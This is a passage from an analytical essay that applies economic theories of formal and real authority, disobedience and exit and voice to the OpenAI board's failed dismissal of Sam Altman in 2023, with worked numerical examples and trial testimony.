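Only OpenAI's directors had the right to choose its chief executive, and Altman's supporters never acquired that right. Economists have studied how someone with the right to decide can still fail to get their way. Other people may know more about the decision, or the decision may only work if other people cooperate. The best-known theory is about knowledge. It fits OpenAI before November 2023 fairly well, but it can't explain why the dismissal failed.

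### How the better-informed person gets their way

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who works for the principal. For example, the principal can be a board of directors and the agents its managers. The paper calls an agent's actual control over a decision "real authority".

In the model, a board and a chief executive must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates them. The board and the chief executive may have different favourites, and some projects would be so harmful that a board that knew nothing would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The choice then goes as follows:

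1. The board and the chief executive both investigate. The board learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the chief executive does so with probability e. Otherwise they learn nothing.
2. A chief executive who has learned the projects' values proposes a favourite.
3. A board that knows the values picks its own favourite, whatever the chief executive proposed. A board that doesn't know them accepts the proposal, because on average it expects to gain something from it.

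The chief executive therefore decides only when the board has learned nothing, which has probability 1 − E, and the chief executive has learned something, which has probability e. For given levels of effort, these events are independent, so the chief executive's real authority is (1 − E)e.

Suppose the board knows enough to choose with probability E = 0.2, and the chief executive with probability e = 0.8. The chief executive decides when only he is informed, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The board makes its own informed choice 20% of the time, and in the remaining 16% neither side knows enough to choose. If E were 0.9 under the same bylaws and e stayed the same, the chief executive's share would fall to 8%.

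### Why a board might choose to know less

A board could reduce the chief executive's real authority by investigating more, but this takes directors' time and gives a chief executive who expects to be overruled less reason to work on proposals. In the model, the chief executive keeps investigating until (1 − E)b = g′(e), where E is the board's investigative effort, e is the chief executive's, b is the personal benefit of getting the favourite project, and g′(e) is the marginal cost of effort. As E rises, the left side shrinks, and so does the chief executive's effort.

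For example, suppose the chief executive's total cost of effort is be²/2, so that e always equals 1 − E. Suppose also that the board's favourite project is worth 1 to the board, and the chief executive's favourite is worth α to it on average. The board can then expect E + (1 − E)eα, before subtracting the cost of its own work.

| Chance that the board knows (E) | Chance that the chief executive knows (e) | Chief executive's real authority | Value to the board if α = 0.9 | Value to the board if α = 0.5 |
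|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.776 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.836 | 0.820 |

If the two sides want nearly the same things (α = 0.9), a board that raises E from 0.2 to 0.5 makes itself worse off, even ignoring the time it spends. It gains some control but loses more from the chief executive's reduced effort. If their aims differ more (α = 0.5), the same change benefits the board. The bottom row shows the best result for the board in both columns, but the board could only achieve it by doing most of the chief executive's research itself, which is hardly possible for directors with other jobs.

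A board may reasonably leave most decisions to its chief executive if it thinks the chief executive probably wants roughly what it wants. OpenAI's directors no longer believed they could rely on Altman in this way.

Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior has too much to supervise or has to decide quickly. Both probably applied at OpenAI, where the outside directors worked elsewhere and the company was releasing products quickly. Having several directors can make this worse because each may leave the investigating to the others. The model predicts this only if the burden of investigating doesn't rise too steeply for each person.

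### What the directors knew about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made it famous, on 30 November 2022, almost a year before the dismissal. Toner said in her May 2024 interview that the board got no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She must have meant the directors who did not work at the company, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board. For this launch, the outside directors' E was apparently zero.

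Taylor and Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, responded in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI's managers may well have thought the launch too minor to report. That is a reasonable defence of their intentions, but it also shows how poorly informed the outside directors were, since managers had decided for them that the launch didn't matter and the directors had no chance to disagree.

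The ChatGPT launch doesn't fit the basic model perfectly, because the outside directors never received a proposal. It is closer to what Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation", in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can stop the project later, but does so only if continuing would do more harm than stopping. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, so withdrawing it would soon have become very damaging. There is no public sign that the directors wanted to withdraw it. But if they had wanted to, hearing about the launch late would have made their formal authority less useful.

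The model also gives a reason why a chief executive might withhold information from the board. Suppose the chief executive gets a personal benefit b from their own favourite project, but only a fraction β of that benefit from the board's favourite. If the board learns the projects' values, it picks its own favourite, and the chief executive can expect βb. If the board learns nothing, the chief executive can expect eb, where e is the chance that the chief executive knows which project is their favourite. Helping the board to learn therefore benefits the chief executive only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the chief executive does better by saying nothing.

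A very well-informed chief executive therefore has the most to lose from a well-informed board, unless the two want almost the same things. Toner's account of ChatGPT fits this prediction, but it fits an ordinary oversight just as well, so it is weak evidence about Altman's motives. It is much better evidence of how little information reached the outside directors.

To learn more about Altman himself, the directors had to rely on another manager. One complaint in Sutskever's memo concerned whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go through the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Murati provided the screenshots for that complaint. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but that in hindsight he had known it only secondhand. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported.

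The model assumes that a principal knows either everything or nothing, and knows which of the two is true. But Sutskever had worked at OpenAI since its founding, was there every day, and still thought he knew something that he didn't. The outside directors had even less opportunity to check.

### Where the model stops

On 17 November 2023 the directors acted like the informed principal in the model. They had gathered information, disagreed with what their agent wanted, and overruled him. In the model, that settles the matter, because an informed principal gets the project they choose.

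Aghion and Tirole were able to leave out the possibility that the agent might quit because, in their model, the superior's decisions never leave the agent worse off, on average, than having no project. They noted that a right to quit would matter if the principal's favourite project could badly hurt the agent. Altman's dismissal hurt him, and hundreds of employees expected it to hurt them too.

A lack of information partly explains the reversal. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the dismissal, so the directors may have known too little about their own employees. If they had foreseen the reaction, they might have delayed the dismissal or prepared it differently. But even a perfect forecast would not by itself have made anyone stay. To explain why the dismissal failed, we also need a theory of what happens when people refuse to go along with a decision.

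### Decisions that need other people's cooperation

*Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) presents a theory in which a principal gives orders that only the agent can carry out. For example, a sales manager can tell the sales staff to promote one product instead of another, but staff who prefer the other product can make a half-hearted effort. The manager can't do the selling alone, so the only punishment is to fire people and replace them.

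A manager's order works only if the manager is willing to fire a worker who disobeys and the worker minds being fired. Suppose having the job done the manager's way is worth 10 to the manager, and a replacement has a 60% chance of wanting to do it that way. Firing a disobedient worker then gains the manager 6 on average, so the threat is credible only if finding and training a replacement costs less than 6.

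Suppose a worker values doing the job their own way at 1 in each of two periods, and a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 as much as one today. If the worker disobeys, they get 1 now and then lose the job. If they obey, they get nothing now but keep the job and can do as they like in the second period, which is worth 0.9 today. The worker therefore gains 0.1 by disobeying, and the threat of dismissal works only if having to find another job would set them back by more than 0.1 in today's terms.

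If either condition fails, the manager may have to let the worker decide, even if the worker knows nothing the manager doesn't. The theory thus explains how people can have effective authority without better information, which Aghion and Tirole's model does not.

OpenAI's directors could not have replaced most of the staff in a few weeks at any price, and Microsoft's offer had removed much of what employees stood to lose by leaving. Marino and colleagues showed that if each additional replacement costs more than the last, a manager may be unable to enforce orders once the workforce is large enough. The directors could probably have replaced ten researchers who refused to work under a new chief executive, but not seven hundred.

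Marino and colleagues also tested the theory on survey data about American organisations from 1996–97 and 2002. Workers had more freedom in how they did their jobs where they were costly to replace and had good opportunities elsewhere. This gives the general idea only moderate support. The survey covered workers' control over their own tasks, which is far less power than the ability to reverse a chief executive's dismissal.

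Their theory differs from that of George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy, who assumed in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999) that a boss can always overrule a subordinate. Such a boss can't permanently give away the right to decide, only promise not to use it. The promise is believable if the boss would lose more from broken trust than from leaving a bad decision alone. Suppose that overruling a subordinate would gain the boss 5 today, but the boss would then lose 1 every year from broken trust. At an interest rate of 10%, losing 1 a year forever is equivalent to losing 10 today, so the boss keeps the promise. If overruling would gain the boss 20, the boss would break it.

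Altman's everyday control of OpenAI was a little like this. The directors had let him run the company for years, and took back control when they decided the stakes were high enough. There is no evidence that they had ever promised not to, but the theory helps explain why staff could feel that the board had broken an understanding even though it had followed the rules. It explains less of what happened next, because it assumes that the boss's decision will take effect.

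Marino and colleagues suggest that the two theories apply to different decisions. Some decisions, such as certain promotions, don't need the subordinate's help, while others succeed only if the subordinate carries them out. Altman's dismissal belonged to both groups, because four directors could remove him on their own, but OpenAI could run without him only if several hundred employees kept working.

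### Access to what the company needs

Many companies would have trouble if most of their staff left, but their owners would usually still have something valuable, such as a mine or a factory. An influential theory by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart traces power inside companies to the ownership of such assets. Contracts can't cover every situation, and the owner of an asset that everyone needs has the strongest position when something unexpected happens.

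Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, ask where power comes from in a company without assets of that kind. They discuss the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi, where institutional investors tried to rein in the chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors kept the same legal rights, but over a much smaller business.

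According to Rajan and Zingales, Saatchi's power came both from his own talent and from his colleagues and clients, who had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. This gave him influence over their talents and their business. A court could not have ordered them to be as useful to someone else.

OpenAI's case is clearly similar, though Saatchi and his colleagues actually left, while OpenAI's staff only threatened to follow Altman. It's also less obvious that everything at OpenAI depended on one person. Its researchers had specialised in working with one another and with the company's models, so even one who cared little about Altman could have had a strong reason to follow the rest of the team.

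*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), by the same two economists, argues that a company can also create power by controlling who can use or work with a critical resource. It argues that giving people such access can be better than giving them ownership, because an employee with access to a valuable machine gains power only by learning to use it well, whereas an owner has power regardless and may have less incentive to specialise.

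On this theory, the directors should have had considerable power over the staff, because the nonprofit controlled the business and could decide who worked with OpenAI's models. A researcher who left would normally lose that access and some of the value of what they had learned about the models. But Microsoft could offer much the same access through its licence and computers, so the directors' control over who worked at OpenAI gave them less power than the theory would otherwise predict.

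Rajan and Zingales thought Saatchi's directors should have acted much earlier and taken part in decisions about who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients. A board that leaves these decisions to the chief executive also lets that person build the relationships on which the company depends. They also recommended giving employees shares that vest gradually, so that leaving is expensive. OpenAI had already done that, but it did not help the directors much once Microsoft was prepared to cover the employees' losses.

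### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman called the two main responses to a failing organisation exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means complaining or organising to change things from within. Hirschman (2018) explained in *Exit and Voice* that an important group can make its complaints much more powerful by threatening to leave. Actually leaving can weaken them, because the people who cared most are no longer there to complain.

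The researchers who resigned on Friday 17 November chose exit, while the staff who signed the letter used voice, backed by a threat of exit, which gave the directors something they could respond to. If the signatories had accepted jobs at ten companies over the weekend, the directors would have had no single group to satisfy and little chance of getting everyone back. By waiting, the staff kept open an outcome that both sides might prefer to a mass departure.

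The political scientist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that exit and voice are separate decisions, so people can do both or neither. Altman, for example, was out of the company from Friday, though not by choice, and spent the next four days arguing about who should run it. He was effective because so many people inside the company wanted him back.

### The board's choice as a calculation

These theories explain how the staff could threaten the directors, but not when the directors should give in. A simple calculation helps with that. Suppose the directors can either insist on the dismissal or yield. Insisting is worth 1 to them if the staff stay and d if the staff leave, while yielding is worth y. These values measure how well each outcome serves the mission as the directors understand it. All the numbers below are invented.

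Let q be the probability that the staff will leave if the directors insist. Insisting is then worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × d on average, which is the same as 1 − q(1 − d). This is greater than y when

q < (1 − y) / (1 − d).

With y at 0.4 and d at 0, the directors should insist only if q, their estimate of the chance that the staff will leave, is below 0.6. If they put it at 30%, insisting is worth 0.7, so they should insist. If they put it at 90%, insisting is worth only 0.1, so they should yield.

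Now suppose that d is 0.4, so that the directors regard losing the staff as no worse than Altman's return. Insisting is then worth at least 0.4 whatever the staff do, so the directors should always insist.

| Value to the directors if the staff leave (d) | Insist if q is below this, when yielding is worth 0.4 | Insist if q is below this, when yielding is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
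| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

By Sutskever's account, he and Toner disagreed about this value, d, when she said that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. If both expected a 90% chance of a walkout, a director with d at 0 would yield, because insisting would be worth 0.1 and yielding 0.4. A director with d at 0.4 would insist, because insisting would then be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. Sutskever and Toner could therefore have voted differently even if they agreed completely about Altman and the staff.

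However, we can't infer Toner's value of d from her remark. A director can believe that a charity is allowed to let its company collapse and still think that the collapse would be much worse than taking back a chief executive she distrusts. The remark rules out the view that the company's survival matters more than anything else, but it fits a d of 0.2 as well as a d of 0.4.

Microsoft's offer probably raised q by making a walkout more likely. It may also have lowered d, because the collapse of OpenAI would no longer have stopped the work. Altman and most of the researchers could have continued at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit would have had no authority over them, so destroying OpenAI would have been a poor option for a director who wanted to keep AGI out of Altman's hands.

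The negotiations raised y, the value of yielding, because the final settlement gave the directors more than the staff letter had offered. Suppose y rose from 0.4 to 0.6. The director with d at 0.4, who would previously have insisted whatever the chance of a walkout, should now yield if that chance is above about two thirds. So a director who was prepared on Monday to see the company collapse could reasonably have accepted a settlement on Tuesday without changing her mind about the mission.

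The calculation treats the board as one person, but if all four directors voted, three had to agree to a reversal. If the four would yield once q rose above 0.6, 0.6, 0.75 and 1 respectively, the dismissal would stand until q passed 0.75, because the first two could not reverse it alone. The outcome therefore depends on the third director to give way, and the most determined director cannot prevent a reversal alone.

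The real decision was also more complicated, because the directors did not know q and could influence it through what they told the staff and whom they appointed. They could also wait, as they did on Sunday when they chose Shear, but waiting was useful only if q might fall or the terms might improve. After Monday's letter they had little reason to expect q to fall, so the main reason to wait was the chance of better terms.

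### Two separate gaps

The OpenAI board's effective authority fell short of its formal authority in two ways. Before a decision, the outside directors often lacked the information they needed to use their rights, as with the release of ChatGPT. After they used their strongest right, the right to dismiss the chief executive, they depended on people who could refuse to cooperate.

Better information would not necessarily have let the board enforce its decision. If a board had its own expert staff to read every launch plan and test result, with E at 0.9 and e at 0.8, its chief executive would have real authority over only 8% of decisions. But the board still couldn't make a dismissal last if nearly all the employees would follow the chief executive to a competitor and the directors couldn't accept the loss of the company.

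Another board might have employees who would work for any competent chief executive, so that q is only 0.05. That board could replace the chief executive with little disruption. But if its directors learn about new products from social media, they may never find out that they have a reason to replace the chief executive.

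## Was the board powerless, or did it use its power badly?

OpenAI's directors faced a threat that few boards could have ignored, but their own mistakes had made it easier to organise. They dismissed a popular chief executive with almost no explanation, warned Microsoft only minutes beforehand and appointed an interim replacement who wanted him back. If these mistakes caused the reversal, a more careful board with the same bylaws could have replaced Altman. But if the directors lost because the staff and Microsoft had good alternatives to an OpenAI without him, more care would have made little difference.

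### Why the directors dismissed Altman

The directors believed that Altman misled them and resisted their oversight. Much of their evidence came from a 52-page memo by Sutskever, who wrote on its first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that the outside directors had asked him for supporting material after he described his concerns to them. He also testified that he thought the directors should fire Altman.

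Many of the memo's examples are about management. Sutskever accused Altman of giving him and Pachocki conflicting accounts of how he planned to run the company. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions in an older dispute, when Amodei was still at OpenAI and wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired.

For a board responsible for safety, a more serious complaint in the memo was that Altman had misreported Kwon's opinion about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati gave a similar account in sworn testimony, saying Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review.

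Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that Murati also approached the directors herself with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the dismissal. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

The outside directors already had doubts of their own. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of part of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. She testified that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", as Robertson and Lopatto reported from the trial. She also accused him of manipulating the board's processes,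 according to the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

McCauley said Altman's honesty mattered so much to the directors because the nonprofit's structure, which was meant to resist pressure from investors, depended on managers keeping the board informed. By late 2023 she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. She had also heard that others at the company were copying Altman's behaviour.

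Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* reports that Zilis, who left the board before the vote, had also become concerned about Altman's candour after several incidents, including a proposal for a large energy supply agreement. She took no part in the dismissal, so she had no need to justify it. But she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness.

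### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the directors had handled it. His denial was mostly about his intentions, so it could be true even if the directors sometimes received wrong information.

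The new board set up a special committee, which hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024:

- The directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, and their public statement gave their reasons accurately.
- Their decision did not come from worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
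- They acted in a hurry. They did not warn key stakeholders, carry out a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond.
- They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor, the new chair, said the review found that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

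OpenAI never published a written report, so outsiders can't see which complaints WilmerHale confirmed. It is unclear whether a full report exists. OODA Loop mentions one that the lawyers submitted, while Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review. But the two had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he should be removed could have restarted the crisis.

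WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but it also agreed that the directors were allowed to dismiss him. A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving that it had no other choice.

The finding about safety is harder to reconcile with the testimony, because the directors' complaints about GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both involved safety reviews. WilmerHale may have meant that the directors objected to what Altman told people about the reviews, not to the products. Sutskever, for example, did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the deployment safety board.

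However, a board that can't rely on what it hears about safety reviews can't supervise safety very well. Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming their version of the facts was true. But his argument doesn't depend on the model having been dangerous, so WilmerHale's finding doesn't answer it.

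### How the directors mishandled the dismissal

In his deposition, Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that the board's process was "rushed" because the directors were "inexperienced" in "board matters". He may not be impartial, since he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and by the time of the trial his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion. But he was criticising a decision he had helped to make, and WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted too quickly.

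The directors had not thoroughly checked the evidence. Sutskever had suggested several colleagues they could talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had, and he remembered no discussion of it. He had not checked Murati's claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

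The board's reliance on Murati made the dismissal harder to explain. Most of the screenshots came from her, so the directors could not easily publish their best examples without exposing her as the source. If they had interviewed five or six other managers first, they might have been able to give the staff examples that did not depend on her.

The directors also relied too much on Murati's support. She had complained about Altman, so they seem to have assumed she would defend his dismissal, but she wanted him to stay. They had a day before the announcement to find this out. They could have asked her to help write the message to staff, and if she had refused, they could have postponed the dismissal or found someone else to take over.

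The directors also prepared poorly outside the company. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city", as Courthouse News reported, and said he could not get clear answers about the reasons for it. He publicly accepted the change of chief executive at first, so the directors had at least some chance of keeping Microsoft neutral if they had been able to explain their decision. More notice alone might not have won him over.

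Trial testimony suggests that the directors had planned little for the days after the dismissal. Sutskever told the jury that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to take in OpenAI's staff, Reuters reported. His vote had been essential to the dismissal, yet for some time he did not know about the best alternative his employees had.

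### Why they acted secretly and quickly

The directors had a good reason for not warning Altman. Sutskever feared that Altman would find a way to stop their discussions, and Toner's complaint that he manipulated board processes supports that fear. The four also acted in writing instead of calling a meeting, which would have given Altman and Brockman two days to organise against the plan.

Altman's opponents also had a fragile majority. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He testified that he discussed her possible departure with Altman and that "at least at one point" he supported it. If Toner had left and a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, Altman's opponents would have had three of the six votes, one too few to remove him.

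McCauley justified acting soon by citing growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". This explains why the directors did not want to put the problem off for years, but not why they couldn't wait another two weeks. The danger of losing their majority might explain that.

Secrecy and preparation partly conflicted, because the directors could not prepare people without telling them. Suppose each person they told had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of letting Altman find out. If they told five people, the chance that he would find out would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If they told twenty, it would be about 64%.

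Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much preparation helps. Suppose the directors value a lasting dismissal at 1, giving way on the terms of a settlement at 0.4, and the collapse of the company at 0. Without preparation, the staff will leave with 90% probability if the directors insist, so insisting is worth only 0.1 and the directors give way and get 0.4. With preparation, the chance of a walkout falls to 50%, and insisting is worth 0.5. But if Altman finds out in advance, he stays and removes his opponents from the board, an outcome the directors value at only 0.2.

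If p is the chance that the chief executive finds out, preparing is worth 0.5(1 − p) + 0.2p. This is more than 0.4 when p is below one third. With a 5% risk per person, the directors can tell at most seven people. They would do best to choose a few people whose support matters most, such as the next chief executive, and find out whether each of them will really give it.

The directors could have prepared better without telling anyone else about their plan, by writing a detailed explanation in advance and publishing it on Friday afternoon. Once Altman knew about the dismissal, keeping quiet no longer protected the plan, though they may have done so to protect Murati or because they feared a lawsuit. Fortune (2023) reported that a lawyer told Toner she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately, because the dismissal might bring down the company. Under that kind of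 pressure, directors might understandably avoid publishing accusations. But their silence still hurt them badly, because they never gave employees a reason to accept the decision.

### What preparation could not have changed

Even a well-planned dismissal would have left Altman free to start another company and the staff free to join it. Microsoft would still have had its licence, its computers and enough money to hire all the staff. Better planning would not have made the researchers easier to replace, and a dismissal at any time could have endangered a future share sale.

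The behaviour of Murati and Sutskever also suggests that a full explanation might not have been enough. They knew more about the complaints than almost any other employees, and the directors took Murati through all their reasons that weekend. Yet both signed the staff letter, and Sutskever voted to bring Altman back. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026) reports that when Sutskever was asked at the trial why he had reversed himself, he called it "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt to save OpenAI. Sutskever wrote the memo and still stopped supporting the dismissal, so it is hard to be confident that reading it would have persuaded hundreds of other people to support the board.

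But Murati and Sutskever made their choices when the company already seemed close to collapse. If the directors had explained themselves on Friday, the staff might have been calmer, and Murati and Sutskever might then have chosen differently. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, so she at least seems to have thought one would help.

People with an outside option also may not want to use it. Most software engineers in San Francisco could find another job, but they do not threaten to resign whenever their company changes its chief executive. The directors only needed to persuade enough of the staff to stay while they still had alternatives, and that might not have been very many people. If employees signed the letter only after seeing others sign, a little more doubt among the first few dozen could have greatly reduced the number of signatures. But Altman and his allies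 would have tried to prevent this by speaking to people individually, so even a convincing explanation might have failed.

### How much of the settlement lasted

The directors still had some power. Altman accepted a settlement that kept him and Brockman off the board, left D'Angelo on it and required an outside investigation. He would have had no reason to accept those terms if the directors had been powerless.

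The most important concession, keeping Altman off the board, lasted less than four months. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that he would rejoin it, along with three new directors: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The investigation was over, and the board had expressed its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. In OpenAI's announcement of Altman's return, the directors who took over in November had promised a board with experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy". None of the three they added in March was known mainly for work on AI safety.

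Other gains also lasted. D'Angelo remained a director, and Brockman did not return to the board. The directors also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline partly addressed the old board's problem getting information, because employees could now report concerns without going through Altman. Its value would depend on whether employees trusted it and whether the directors acted on the reports.

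The new board was in one respect better placed to dismiss Altman than the old one, whose outside directors had needed an insider's vote. In March 2024 he was the only employee among seven directors, and any four of the other six could outvote him. But they had just endorsed him, and they knew what had happened to the directors who tried to remove him. The settlement left Altman with less formal power on the board than he had before the dismissal, though he probably had more effective authority over his own job.

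The directors therefore won part of what they wanted, but they failed in their aim of replacing Altman. By March he had his job, his board seat and the new directors' public support. The old directors' biggest mistake in the negotiations may have been to accept an investigation without requiring OpenAI to publish a written report. A report could have put their reasons on record whatever the new directors decided.

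### What a better-prepared board could have expected

The explanations make different predictions about a board with the same rights, the same complaints and several more weeks to prepare.

| Main reason for the reversal | What better preparation would have achieved |
|---|---|
| Poor execution | Fewer people threaten to leave, Microsoft works with the new chief executive, and the dismissal lasts |
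| The staff's and Microsoft's outside options | The threat may take longer to organise, but the directors still have to take Altman back |
| A bargain in which both sides had some power | Altman may still return, but on terms that are better for the directors and last longer |

The evidence rules out the most extreme answers. The directors had some power, since they obtained concessions that the staff letter had not offered. Lack of information was not the only problem, because Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons for the removal and still changed sides or refused to support the board.

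It is much harder to tell whether good preparation would have made the dismissal last. Many employees already supported Altman on Saturday, before Microsoft's offer, but by then they had gone a day without a proper explanation. The directors never gave staff detailed examples during the five days, so nobody knows how employees would have reacted to such examples.

Later events don't settle the matter either. Toner publicly accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and many of the complaints came out again at the trial, but Altman was still chief executive when he testified in May 2026. This could mean that most employees would never have found the complaints convincing. But tolerating an established chief executive's faults is easier than threatening to resign to get him back, so employees who tolerated Altman in 2026 might still have accepted a well-explained dismissal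 in 2023.

Better preparation would probably have given the directors a real chance of replacing Altman, though perhaps less than an even one. It would more certainly have helped them in the negotiations. With a successor who supported them and a published account of their reasons, they could have held out longer, and Altman would have found it harder to rejoin the board after an investigation that the public saw only in summary.

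## How much can a single episode show about who controls a company?

The power to dismiss a chief executive can remain in a company's bylaws for decades without anyone using it. OpenAI's directors used theirs, and the public could watch what happened. The episode answers a few questions well, although by the usual definitions it wasn't a natural experiment (an event that researchers did not arrange but that lets them observe the effect of a change).

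### What a natural experiment needs

*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, a framework for health researchers, defines a natural experiment broadly as an event outside the researcher's control that divides a population into people who experience a change and people who don't, or who experience less of it. *Natural Experiments* (2020), by the political scientist Rocío Titiunik, adds that chance must help to decide who experiences the change, through an outside factor. Titiunik warns against treating a natural experiment as a slightly imperfect randomised trial, because nobody knows the odds of experiencing the change, which the researcher would set in a trial.

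Under either definition, researchers need a change, a comparison and some reason to think that nothing else caused the result. Suppose a court in one state unexpectedly lets companies stop their staff from joining competitors, while the law in the next state stays the same. Before the ruling, 8 out of every 100 dismissed chief executives in each state get their jobs back (all these numbers are invented). Afterwards, the rate is 3 in 100 in the first state and 7 in 100 in the second. It fell by 5 where the law changed and by 1 where it didn't, so the ruling seems to have reduced it by 4. That estimate would be wrong if something else, such as a local recession that made other jobs scarce, had affected only the first state.

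### What the OpenAI case supplies

There is good evidence that the dismissal caused the staff revolt. There is no sign that OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave on 16 November 2023. By the end of 20 November nearly all of them were, and they gave the dismissal as the reason in their letter. It is hard to think of another cause that could have had this effect in four days.

It is much harder to learn why the dismissal failed. For that, we would want to compare it with a case in which Microsoft offered no jobs, or one in which the directors explained their decision on the first afternoon. There was only one attempt at one company, so the rival explanations of the board's defeat all have to fit the same result.

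Conditions changed during the five days, but Shear's appointment, Microsoft's offer and the first 500 signatures all came between Sunday evening and Monday morning. If Microsoft had waited until Wednesday, we could have seen how many people signed without its public offer.

The timing wasn't random either. Sutskever waited for a board that might support him, and the opportunity came a few weeks before employees expected to sell units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The same dismissal in the spring of 2024, after the sale, might have met less resistance, or just as much, since most employees would still have owned units whose value depended on the company.

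The episode may contain a better natural experiment. Staff units began to vest after one year, so someone who joined in November 2022 had units to sell in December 2023, while someone who joined in January 2023 did not. If everyone with vested units could sell, a researcher could compare how quickly the two groups signed. The groups should be similar in most other ways, although ChatGPT came out between those dates and may have attracted different recruits. Economist Writing Every Day suggested that the organisers could email everyone a Google Doc. If they did, its version history might still show when each name appeared, but nobody has published such a record.

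### The decisions nobody tested

The directors tested whether they could dismiss a popular chief executive at a company whose staff could easily find other work. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he never got his seat back. Even within these five days, the board's effective authority varied by decision.

The episode did not test whether the board could halt a model's release. Stopping a launch would require cooperation from far fewer people than making Altman's dismissal last, which depended on several hundred people continuing to work under someone they had not chosen. An indefinite halt would be harder to maintain than a short delay, because it could threaten the value of everyone's units and the company's ability to raise money.

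Refusing a budget would have been another kind of test. A board can refuse a budget only if it is shown one, and by then managers may already have signed the contracts. The directors would also have needed to know enough about computing costs to say which spending they objected to. These limits depend little on whether the staff like the chief executive.

The episode also provides little evidence about whether a board could remove an unpopular chief executive. If most of OpenAI's researchers had wanted Altman to leave, Microsoft's offer would have been much less useful to him, because he could not have brought a team. The directors might then have succeeded in removing him despite their poor explanation and lack of preparation.

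### Market Basket, Uber and IZA

Cases from other organisations can provide some of the missing comparison. Those below differ in who held formal power and who won.

| Case | Formal power | Counter-pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Four of six directors could dismiss the chief executive | Nearly all staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered jobs | He returned within five days |
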